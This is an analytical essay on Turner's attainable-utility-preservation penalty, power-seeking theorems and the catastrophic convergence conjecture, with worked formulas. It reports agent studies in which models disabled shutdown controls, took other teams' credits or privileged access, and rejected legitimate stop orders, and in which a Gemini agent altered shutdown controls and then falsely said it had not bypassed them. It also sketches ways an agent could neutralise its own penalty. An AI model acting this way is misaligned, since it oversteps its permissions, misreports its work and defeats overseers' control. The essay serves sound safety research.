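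Turner found it surprising that anything should matter to agents regardless of their goals, because AI alignment researchers are used to results showing that no single method or argument works for everything. On AXRP he explained intuitively that your ability to do one thing is often correlated with your ability to do another. If you die you can do neither, and if you become faster you can probably do both better. He said he had no formal explanation for this when he wrote the first AUP paper in 2019, and that he wrote his paper on power to find out what about the structure of the world causes it.

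### A PhD place and a shop voucher

One reader said that being admitted to a PhD program at the University of California, Berkeley, felt pretty impactful. Admission made it possible to learn more about AI alignment and to spend time with friends in the Bay Area, though the reader had to do some work to make these happen. Neither is something that every agent would want. The reader didn't value being a Berkeley student for its own sake, and the impact wasn't mainly a gain in general ability, although the university does pay its PhD students.

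The reader's simplified version was a non-transferable $100 voucher for GameStop, a chain of video game shops. Nobody wants the voucher for itself, and it helps only people who want what GameStop sells.

Turner's definition classifies an impact by how many different goals it affects. The place and the voucher are useful for only a few goals, so their impact is mostly value impact, even though both are means. These cases would be a problem if value impact meant a change in something you value for its own sake, and objective impact meant a change in your means. If the voucher were transferable and you could sell it for $90, it would be nearly as good as cash, and most of its impact would become objective. Whether an impact is objective can therefore depend on whether there is a market for the thing you gained or lost, as well as on the thing itself.

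Another reader doubted that there was a robust distinction between the two kinds of impact. Turner took this to be a question about where to draw the line, whether at impacts that matter to 50% of all agents, 10%, or 0.01%. He declined to choose one. He thought that any natural impact affects either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, so it should usually be obvious which kind it is. The exceptions would be strange events, such as something that switched off every agent whose goal, written out in code, started with a 0.

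He doesn't need an exact boundary. We can usefully distinguish hills from mountains without agreeing on a height, and no formula in his theory depends on a cutoff. But the claim that natural impacts are nearly all at one end or the other seems wrong. The collapse of a town's only bridge is an ordinary event, yet it is a problem only for residents who want something on the far bank, and they could easily be half the town.

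Any such percentage also depends on which agents we count. Half of the residents might need the bridge, but almost none of the robots that value only pebbles would, unless there are pebbles on the far bank. So "nearly any agent" has no definite meaning until we specify the possible goals and how much weight each one has.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make this choice explicit. They adopt a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives you power because it helps with many goals, while a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. To measure power, they calculate the optimal value for each possible reward function and take the average:

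$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions that sets how much weight each goal gets, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ when the goal is $R$. Rewards in this paper depend on the agent's state. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front divides by the sum of the weights on all future steps, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This turns total reward, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, into an average reward per step.

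Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with three rooms, picks one, and stays there for good. There are three equally likely goals, and each gives a reward of 1 per step in its own room and 0 everywhere else. With all the rooms open, the agent can fully achieve whichever goal it has. For each goal,

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - 0\right) = 1,$$

so the agent's power is 1. If somebody closes the first room, the first goal falls from 1 to 0 and the other two stay at 1, so its power is $(0+1+1)/3 = 2/3$. If somebody destroys the agent, all three goals fall to 0 and so does its power.

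The closed room matters to one goal in three, so it is a value impact. It falls somewhere in the middle of the range that Turner thought was nearly empty. Destruction matters to every goal on the list, so it is an objective impact.

The loss of power depends heavily on how permanent the closure is. If the agent can reopen the door in one step, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value it can achieve for the first goal falls only to 0.9, and its power falls to about 0.97. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards are between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. An agent that cares enough about the future therefore loses almost no power from a change it can quickly undo.

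Power also depends on whether the agent can stay in the states it reaches, not just on how many it can reach. In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it must return from the second state immediately. If its goal favors the second state, it can be there only every other step. When the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, its power at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.59. That is more than the 1/2 it would have if it were stuck in one state, and less than the 2/3 it would have if it could stay in either state.

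### The answer depends on which goals we count

The three-room example gave the agent only three possible goals, and none of them rewarded being destroyed. Suppose instead that a goal assigns a reward to each room and to being destroyed, with each reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues use a similar distribution in their examples. The agent picks the room with the highest reward, and the highest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average.

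| | One goal for each room | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All three rooms open | 1 | 3/4 |
| One room closed for good | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Agent destroyed | 0 | 1/2 |

Closing a room now causes a loss of 1/12 instead of 1/3. That room was the best option for only a third of the goals, and the second-best option for those goals is worse by 1/4 on average. Destruction causes a loss of 1/4 instead of 1.

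A destroyed agent has a power of 1/2 because the formula treats destruction as one more state, with a reward that is 1/2 on average, and the agent "receives" that reward forever without doing anything. We therefore learn little from the level of power on its own and have to compare one state with another under the same distribution. In both columns, destruction reduces power three times as much as closing a room does.

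A more extreme choice of distribution over goals can reverse the ranking. If the only possible goal rewards being destroyed, the destroyed state has the most power. Turner and colleagues point this out and ask in what sense that state then has "less" power. They answer by proving that, for most distributions over goals, a state with more options has at least as much power as a comparable state with fewer.

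Turner had noticed a simpler exception in his informal posts. An agent that considers every outcome equally good loses nothing when the asteroid hits it. He set such agents aside because people aren't like this and nobody is likely to build one, since it wouldn't do much. He also called them contrived in a technical sense, because they have very little weight under any reasonable distribution of goals. This is true for the random rewards above, since the probability that several independent random numbers are exactly equal is zero.

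Agents that would *prefer* to be destroyed are harder to dismiss. With three rooms and random rewards, the destroyed state has the highest of the four rewards a quarter of the time, so destruction benefits a quarter of the possible agents and hurts the rest. Three quarters is too few to count as "nearly any agent". With $n$ rooms, $1/(n+1)$ of agents benefit, or 1 in 100 with 99 rooms. On this way of counting, death is bad for almost every goal because it is usually only one of the many outcomes a living agent can choose. The asteroid is therefore an objective impact in a world as varied as ours, but it would be good for half of all random goals in a world with a single room.

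The random distribution isn't a neutral choice either, because people's goals aren't uniformly distributed and few people want to be destroyed. If we count only goals that people actually have, death becomes bad for nearly everyone even when there are few rooms. Losing access to the closed room might matter to nobody, or to everybody if the room is the kitchen. The result therefore depends heavily on which distributions count as "reasonable", to use Turner's word, and we can't determine that mathematically.

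Averaging also hides whether a loss affects one goal or all of them, which the distinction between value and objective impact was supposed to show. In the example of three goals with one room each, suppose that all the rooms stay open but an unreliable power supply makes each one give its reward only two thirds of the time. The attainable utility for each goal falls from 1 to 2/3, and so does the average. The agent's power is the same as it was with one room closed, although closing the room ruined one goal and left the others intact. An agent that only wants what is in the second room would lose a third of its attainable utility to the faulty supply and nothing to the closed room.

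## Why would limiting an agent's own power protect anyone else?

Turner asks readers to imagine that they have built a settlement and somebody takes it over, fortifies it and hires thugs to keep them out. The new owner can farm the land, trade its goods, or leave and let the builders have it back, while the builders can do almost nothing with it. The owner could still give them what they want, but he might not.

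By Turner's definition, the takeover has an impact on the builders because their attainable utility has fallen. But if the new owner were a machine, Turner's proposed penalty would depend on how much the *machine's* ability had risen. In this example the owner gains what the builders lose, but either change can happen without the other. A machine that learns chemistry becomes more able without taking anything from anybody, and a machine could conceivably start a pandemic without getting any better at its own task. So Turner needs a reason to expect that limiting the machine's power will protect people whose abilities the penalty doesn't measure.

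### The missing premise

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of Turner's coauthors on the paper about power, set out the problem in a discussion with him. His argument goes like this:

1. An event has an impact on an agent when it changes that agent's attainable utility.
2. To prevent catastrophe by penalizing impact, designers therefore have to penalize the AI system for changing a *human's* attainable utility.
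3. The AI system's reward function $R_A$ differs from the human's, $R_H$. If they were the same, nobody would need a penalty.
4. The human has to remain able to pursue $R_H$, but the penalty restrains the AI system's pursuit of $R_A$. Why should that protect the human?

Shah suggested that the effect on other agents may depend entirely on how much power the AI system has. Suppose that as long as the system's power is low, every other agent can pursue its own goals about as well as if the system didn't exist. Suppose also that restraining the system's pursuit of $R_A$ keeps its power low. Then the penalty protects the human even though $R_H$ doesn't appear in it.

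Shah thought that keeping the system's power low would probably work, but he doubted that a penalty based on $R_A$ would keep it low unless the penalty was so heavy that the system did nothing. He also wasn't sure what it would mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner's main argument is for the claim Shah found more plausible, that a system that doesn't gain much power leaves people able to get what they want.

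### Why catastrophes might come from seeking power

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for you if it destroys your ability to get what you want, and an objective catastrophe if it does this to many agents, as the asteroid would.

Most machines would have no reason to want such an event for its own sake. Turner thinks the danger comes from competition. Whatever a machine's goal is, the future that would happen anyway is probably not the best one for that goal, so the machine benefits from more control. It can gain some control without getting in anyone's way, but eventually it needs resources that others are using.

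Agents can compete like this even if they have the same reward function. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, who each receive reward for their own power. Ogre needs resources for most things it might want to do, and Giant keeps those resources from Ogre to protect its own power. They are like two people who each want as much coffee as possible for themselves.

He summarized this as the catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC), the conjecture that goals not aligned with ours "tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Here, a goal is aligned if every policy that is best for it, and stays best as the agent cares more about the future, does what people want.

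Turner derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people can still achieve a reasonable amount of what they value in the long run if they keep control over the future. The second is that a machine's only realistic incentive to take that control away is to gain power for its own goal.

Turner defends the claim about human control by arguing that the *ability* to achieve human values is less fragile than the values themselves. The claim might seem too optimistic because human values are complicated and a future that leaves out one of them could be terrible. An agent that only values universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe can lose everything in a second, but much of what people value adds up over many places and times. With enough energy, time and competence, they can build something good even after a disaster elsewhere.

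This is plausible for humanity as a whole, but it means that only very large harms count. If a machine ruins one town, humanity still controls its future, so the ruin isn't a catastrophe in Turner's sense.

Turner acknowledges exceptions to the claim about incentives. A machine whose goal was to hurt people would cause a catastrophe for its own sake, and he adds the word "realistically" to exclude such "evil" goals. A machine could also cause a catastrophe by accident, such as by mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war. Turner replies that the conjecture is about what makes catastrophic policies *optimal*, and such an accident doesn't help the machine.

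Shah was happy with this restriction because he believed that researchers should mainly try to prevent AI systems from intentionally causing catastrophes. He didn't think they should try to guarantee that the systems never make accidental mistakes. Someone who worries mostly about accidents will find the conjecture much less useful.

### "Tend to" is weaker than "only if"

From the conjecture, Turner infers that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. One reader objected that this is a fallacy, since "if A, then B" doesn't imply "if not A, then not B". Turner answered that the conjecture means something else: for goals that aren't evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then this is because of power-seeking. Write $C$ for "the optimal policy is catastrophic" and $P$ for "the optimal policy seeks power". Then

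$$C \Rightarrow P, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \neg P \Rightarrow \neg C.$$

This inference is valid, but its premise is stronger than the conjecture as Turner published it. Another commenter compared the published wording to the sentence "People teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen." That sentence is true, but it doesn't imply that they would live if they had oxygen. The commenter suggested making Turner's explanation the official wording, because readers might accept the weak claim and then draw conclusions that need the strong one. Turner later edited the post, but the conjecture still includes "tend to."

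Suppose that 90 out of 100 unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, 88 of them because of power-seeking and two for some other reason. The weak claim is true here, but removing the incentive to seek power still leaves at least two catastrophes. There could be more, because an agent that can't benefit from gaining power will choose its next best plan, and for some of the 88 goals that plan might be catastrophic in another way. The weak claim doesn't cover these plans, because they weren't optimal before.

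A penalty also doesn't completely remove the incentive to take over, because the agent weighs the penalty against its reward for the task. If the penalty weight is too small, a large enough reward can still make a takeover worthwhile. Turner assumes at this stage that designers have chosen the weight well, and expects that as they make the penalty milder, they will find reasonable plans before dangerous ones.

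The conjecture is also limited to optimal policies in the real world, or in another complex environment that several agents share. The best policy for tic-tac-toe, for example, doesn't involve taking over anything. Turner also considers one capable AI system at a time, so he leaves out the risks that arise when many people deploy such systems. Shah called the reasoning intuitive "but certainly not ironclad", which seems right.

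### Make paperclips, but don't gain power

The proposal that follows from the conjecture is to give an agent a task and penalize it for gaining power, in the everyday sense of the word. Turner first describes it without a formula so that readers can judge the idea separately from any attempt to implement it.

Turner's example is an agent that makes paperclips. The penalty should stop the agent from building lots of factories or copying itself, since both would greatly increase what it can do. But the penalty shouldn't make the agent do nothing, because then it would get no reward for paperclips. Turner hopes the agent will make production slightly more efficient. In his drawing, it reads a book called *Paperclips for Dummies* and makes a few extra paperclips.

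One reader asked whether an agent that has to invent a better solar cell would be allowed to start by reading a materials science textbook, since the knowledge would increase its power. Turner replied that it depends on how much power the agent gains from the book compared with other plans, because the agent prefers plans that don't gain unnecessary power. Another reader asked what would stop the agent from persuading somebody else to fill the world with paperclips while its own power stayed the same. Turner thought this plan would increase the agent's ability to get paperclips made, so the penalty would apply.

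If the idea works, it avoids several problems that made earlier impact measures difficult:

- The designers don't have to teach the agent what people value, or even which objects in its environment are people.
- The agent doesn't need to describe the world in the same terms as its designers. A measure of broken vases requires a concept of a vase, but the agent can calculate its attainable utility from its own reward function.
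- Distant changes, such as the jumbling of unreachable stars, don't dominate the penalty, because they don't affect what the agent can do.
- The agent doesn't have to trace every consequence of its actions. Turner imagines an agent in a maze that somehow causes a tornado if it goes north and a volcanic eruption if it goes south. It can ignore both and consider only how much power it expects to gain.

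But if the tornado destroys a village and the agent's power stays the same, the penalty is zero. The agent avoids difficult questions about its effects on people because it doesn't measure those effects. Turner can accept this because he aims to remove the *reason* for a catastrophe. He criticizes earlier measures for working like tripwires. If designers penalize physical change, the agent still has a reason to seek power over us, and it will look for a catastrophic plan that causes very little physical change. If the conjecture is right, a well-chosen penalty on power removes the agent's reason to look for such a plan.

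Turner admitted that the penalty also restrains an agent with good intentions. An AI system meant to make the future safe on its own, for instance by stopping other people's dangerous systems, would need a lot of power, and the penalty would probably prevent it from gaining that power. He suggested that agents with the penalty could still be competitive at tasks of limited scope, such as construction or perhaps answering questions. They would perform worse on other tasks, and he agreed with a reader that competition would tempt developers to weaken the penalty. He still expected such agents to be useful, because their reward functions contain some information about what we want and because we could switch them off if we didn't like what they were doing.

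### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues proved theorems that are the most precise evidence that machines with many different goals would have a reason to seek power. They count goals in an unusual way, by taking any reward function and considering every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. They say that one action "tends to" be optimal compared with another if it is optimal for more of these rearrangements.

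Suppose a machine that maximizes its long-run average reward can let somebody switch it off permanently, or it can stay on and settle in either a workshop or a library. If it receives 3 per step for being off, 2 in the workshop and 1 in the library, it should accept being switched off. But being off has the highest reward in only two of the six ways to assign these rewards to the three states, and staying on is optimal in the other four. Independent random rewards give the same proportions, but here the result holds for any three different rewards.

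The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If moving left leads straight into a ghost, most rearrangements of any reward function favor another direction, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes and a dead one can reach only the final screen. This holds even though few of those rearrangements resemble the real scoring rules.

The theorems assume finitely many states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. The version that holds at every discount factor also needs a strict symmetry, in which the options that follow one action include, after relabeling the states, a copy of those that follow the other. Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption with a theorem that extends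 comparisons of power to policies within a small margin of the best one, but a real system might be much further from optimal.

A more serious limitation for AUP is that the theorems don't cover how an agent's power-seeking affects anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers others. Even if they proved the conjecture, it would only show that seeking power leads to harm. AUP needs the converse, that catastrophic harm comes only from seeking power. Similarly, showing that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't show that nonsmokers never get it.

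In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorems tell us much about what machines will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that to predict a catastrophe, we need to know that machines will want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it, not just that power is useful to them.

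He also thinks counting rearrangements is misleading. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, designers don't choose an AI system's rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

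In his other example, "Dreamland", Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, going to Dreamland tends to be optimal, so we could make machines safe by telling them about it. If a clever machine would instead see that all these states are basically the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior. This is a strong objection to using the theorems as predictions, because the result depends on how finely we divide the world into states.

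Thorstad's arguments weaken the case that machines will probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. They weaken Turner's inference much less, because they don't suggest that a catastrophe would come from anything else. If Thorstad is right, the danger AUP protects us from is less likely.

He is less convincing when he appeals to the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. But an agent's actions can differ from its statements. In one test, a Gemini agent modified the controls that would have shut down a costly process and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them.

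### What trained agents do

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes that test, in which ten language models attempted seven computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget, using an account with more privileges or disabling a shutdown control. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these.

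When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points, to almost zero. So the agents mostly took extra resources or access because doing so helped with their task, which is the kind of incentive that Turner's penalty should reduce.

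The agents' behavior was far from a plan to take over, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. One agent, running on GLM-5.1, transferred the 500 credits it lacked from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same situation, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Simple measures also helped. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents facing a blocked procedure took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem.

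Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux system for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another language model flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the tasks. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it saw a list of future tasks and started on them without instructions, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the task than power-seeking. The true rate could be higher, since the researchers told the judging model not to count routine use of administrator privileges and assumed the unflagged cases were harmless after checking only a sample.

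Before correction, the rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer, which is a reason for caution about longer and harder work. Companies have since released stronger models, and in 2026 some disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during security evaluations. These incidents show that agents can obtain access nobody meant to give them. But agents in a hacking test have already been told to break into things, so we can't conclude that agents with most other goals would do the same.

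In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the expectation that power-seeking increases as training brings a system closer to an optimal policy. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 published versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different stages of training, and used another model to judge whether the answers expressed ideas such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior.

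| Stage of training | Answers with such ideas |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, after imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

More optimization therefore didn't steadily produce more talk of power. The exact percentages are unreliable, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. The reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, where power is of little use, so the result is weak evidence about goals that a machine could pursue better by controlling resources.

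*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that optimizing a badly specified objective often leads to bad outcomes, but that most published examples are benign. The benign examples are compatible with Turner's conjecture, since he wouldn't expect a catastrophe from a system that is far from optimal or has little opportunity to gain power.

These tests mostly measure how often agents seek power, whereas AUP depends on whether agents can do serious harm without it. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues also sent the agent a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts because it took them for an attacker's trick, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Nobody was hurt, and the researchers counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. They are still relevant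 to AUP because Turner expects people to be able to switch off an agent that hasn't gained power over them, and these agents ignored a legitimate order to stop because they didn't believe it was genuine.

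## How is a penalty on the primary goal alone calculated?

An agent that maximizes a number can't follow the instruction "make paperclips, but don't gain power" until someone writes it as a formula. Turner tried to do this on 27 February 2020. He started from AUP's existing formula and changed it four times, each time to fix a defect.

The original formula has an auxiliary goal as well as the primary goal $R$. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a 2020 post from the same sequence, the agent receives

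$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\left|Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)} \tag{1}$$

The numerator is the difference between how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal after taking action $a$ and how well it could after doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the value of doing nothing turns this difference into a proportion, so the scale of the auxiliary goal's rewards doesn't matter. Designers who want several auxiliary goals can average the penalties. Turner and colleagues suggest reading $\lambda$ loosely as the designers' estimate of how badly they may have specified $R$.

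### Why drop the auxiliary goal?

Turner asks what would happen if a very intelligent agent had survival as its auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 for each step it is switched on. This looks like a good stand-in for power, because an agent that collects resources or takes over the world becomes more able to survive, so the penalty applies.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so surviving forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If the agent does nothing now, its designers will switch it off before it can stop them, and its survival value is 5. Making itself impossible to switch off raises this value from 5 to 10, so the penalty is $\lambda(10-5)/5 = \lambda$.

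But the agent could avoid the penalty by first building a machine that monitors its behavior. Whenever the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine holds the agent's survival value at 5. The agent can then take over whatever it likes to make paperclips, which greatly increases its ability to achieve its own goal. The penalty is still zero because the formula compares 5 with 5.

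Turner argues that agents usually gain power in order to achieve their own goals better. If designers select strongly for plans that score well on $R$ and don't increase some other measure of power, they should expect the agent to find plans that make it more able to achieve $R$ without increasing that measure. His remedy was to measure the agent's ability to achieve $R$ itself, which can't stay the same while the agent becomes more able to achieve $R$.

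### A clip by hand or a factory

To see what each version of the formula does, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every paperclip, and $\gamma$ is again 0.9. On each step it can wait, make one clip by hand, or build a factory. Building takes one step and earns nothing, but the factory then makes 10 clips on every later step without any help.

A finished factory is worth $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. The values at the start are therefore

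$$Q^*(\text{build}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 100 = 90,$$

$$Q^*(\varnothing) = 0 + 0.9 \times 90 = 81,$$

$$Q^*(\text{hand}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 90 = 82.$$

Building is the best move, so $V^* = 90$. The action values for waiting and for handwork are high because they include the value of building the factory on the next step. An agent that works by hand forever collects only $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

In this example, the designers would like the agent to work by hand. Equation 2 puts $R$ in place of the auxiliary goal and makes the penalty

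$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\right|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)} \tag{2}$$

The penalty for making a clip by hand is $\lambda(82-81)/81 = \lambda/81$, and the penalty for building the factory is $\lambda(90-81)/81 = 9\lambda/81$. The factory gets the larger penalty, as it should, but the agent incurs it only once, whereas it incurs the handwork penalty with every clip. In total, handwork forever is worth $10 - 10\lambda/81$ and the factory is worth $90 - 9\lambda/81$. The factory is therefore better whatever $\lambda$ is, so no penalty weight makes the agent work by hand. Above $\lambda = 810$, the factory's total is negative too, and the agent does best by waiting forever.

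The trouble is that $Q^*_R(s,a)$ includes the reward for the current step, so the penalty also applies to doing the task. Equation 3 leaves the current reward out and compares only the states in which the agent might find itself next:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')]\right|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)} \tag{3}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $s''$ is the state that follows doing nothing. After making a clip by hand the agent is back where it started, with an attainable utility of 90, and the same is true after waiting. The penalty is zero. After building, its attainable utility is 100, so the penalty is $10\lambda/81$. Handwork now beats the factory when

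$$90 - \frac{10\lambda}{81} < 10,$$

which means when $\lambda$ exceeds 648.

This repair has a drawback, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out to Turner. Under equation 3, the agent can take as much reward as it likes on the current step, provided that it is no better or worse placed to earn reward afterwards. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the agent from doing something terrible for a large immediate reward. The change is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whatever immediate reward $R$ offers.

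### Dividing by the disadvantage of inaction

Turner next worried about the denominator, $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$, which is the value of waiting. It grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrinks just when it should matter most. He also suspected that equal gains in attainable utility aren't equally dangerous. If 1 is the most an agent could achieve, it might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 is a much smaller gain, but it probably involves taking power away from people.

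A reader had found a related problem in equation 1, where adding the same constant to every reward changes the penalty. Suppose our agent receives 90 extra clips per step whatever it does, which adds 900 to every value. Building the factory still raises its attainable utility by 10, but the value of waiting is now 981, so the penalty under equation 3 falls from $10\lambda/81$ to $10\lambda/981$, about a twelfth of what it was.

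Equation 4 divides by the *disadvantage of inaction* instead, which is how much the agent loses by waiting for one step when it could have made its best move:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')]\right|}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)} \tag{4}$$

The disadvantage is $90 - 81 = 9$ in the original example and $990 - 981 = 9$ with the extra income, so the penalty for building is $10\lambda/9$ either way. If the disadvantage is zero, as it is once the factory is running, waiting is the best move, and Turner has the agent wait.

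The new denominator makes the penalty heavier, but mainly it changes how the penalty depends on the size of the gain. When neither the best move nor waiting earns any immediate reward, $V^*_R(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')]$ and $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')]$. The denominator is then $\gamma$ times the numerator, so the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$ however much the agent gains.

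Turner wanted something like this so that the penalty wouldn't vanish when the measured gain is small. But the penalty also stops growing when the gain is large. If the factory made ten million clips per step instead of ten, the penalty for building it would still be $10\lambda/9$, while the reward would be a million times greater. The agent would then prefer making clips by hand only if $\lambda$ exceeded about 81 million. In both cases, the agent is penalized for taking its best step, by an amount that doesn't depend on how much that step changes.

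### Penalizing increases only

The formulas so far penalize losses of ability in the same way as gains. This makes sense for auxiliary goals, because it discourages the agent from breaking things that other goals might need. But when the penalty uses $R$ alone, penalizing losses discourages the agent from settling for less ability to achieve $R$.

Suppose our agent could instead cut up the steel it was saving for the factory and immediately make 5 clips from it. It could then make clips only by hand, so its attainable utility would fall from 90 to 10. Under equation 4, the penalty is $80\lambda/9$, eight times the penalty for building the factory, even though the designers would much prefer an agent that gave up the factory.

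Equation 5, Turner's final version, counts only increases:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')],\,0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)} \tag{5}$$

The agent can now cut up the steel without paying anything. The penalties for the original choices stay as they were under equation 4.

| | One clip by hand | Building the factory | Handwork wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
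| Equation 2 | $\lambda/81$ | $9\lambda/81$ | never |
| Equation 3 | 0 | $10\lambda/81$ | $\lambda > 648$ |
| Equation 4 | 0 | $10\lambda/9$ | $\lambda > 72$ |
| Equation 5 | 0 | $10\lambda/9$ | $\lambda > 72$ |

Turner says that the penalty on a step is generally at most $\lambda$. In this example it is slightly more because $\gamma$ is only 0.9. The difference disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

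None of equations 2 to 5 protects things the agent has no use for. The auxiliary goals provided that protection, and Turner gave it up when he replaced them with $R$. Breaking a vase doesn't change how many paperclips the agent can make, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it, whether or not the formula counts losses.

The designers still have to choose which action counts as "doing nothing". Turner thought that even an action picked at random would work, and that a choice causes trouble only if it systematically makes the agent better at achieving $R$. The example supports this. With handwork as the standard of comparison, the penalty for building is $10\lambda/(90-82) = 10\lambda/8$, about the same as before. With building as the standard, the denominator is zero, so under the rule for that case the agent takes the standard action and builds the factory.

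### Could the agent get better at the penalized goal instead?

The agent maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$, which is $R$ minus the penalty, rather than $R$ itself. So it might become much more able to collect $R_{\text{AUP}}$ while its ability to collect $R$ stays the same, and the problem with the auxiliary goal would return in a new form.

Turner answers this with a short argument. The penalty is never negative, so no policy can collect more $R_{\text{AUP}}$ than $R$. This includes the policy that is best for $R_{\text{AUP}}$, and therefore in every state

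$$V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s) \leq V^*_R(s).$$

Keeping the agent from becoming very good at $R$ is enough to keep it from becoming very good at its penalized goal. The designers know $R$ because they wrote it.

The inequality is correct, but the upper bound can be far above the actual value. With $\lambda = 100$, the factory is worth $90 - 111.1 = -21.1$ to the agent, so its best plan is handwork and $V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ is 10, while the upper bound is 90. Suppose the agent finds a one-step maneuver that removes all later penalties. Its ability to achieve $R$ is still 90 afterwards, so equation 5 gives the maneuver a penalty of zero. The agent can then build the factory without penalty, so the maneuver is worth $0.9 \times 90 = 81$, compared with 10 for handwork.

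In a footnote, Turner acknowledged that the penalized value could rise as far as the bound, but said he didn't think this was a big deal. It seems more serious than that, because an agent under a heavy penalty has the most to gain from removing it. The bound helps only if the agent can't find a way to do so, and Stuart Armstrong soon described one that exploits the comparison with inaction.

Turner also assumes that the agent can instantly calculate the best policy from any state. A real system would have to estimate these values. The inequality holds for the true values, but an agent could still find actions that affect its power in ways the estimates don't capture.

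### Starting high and lowering λ

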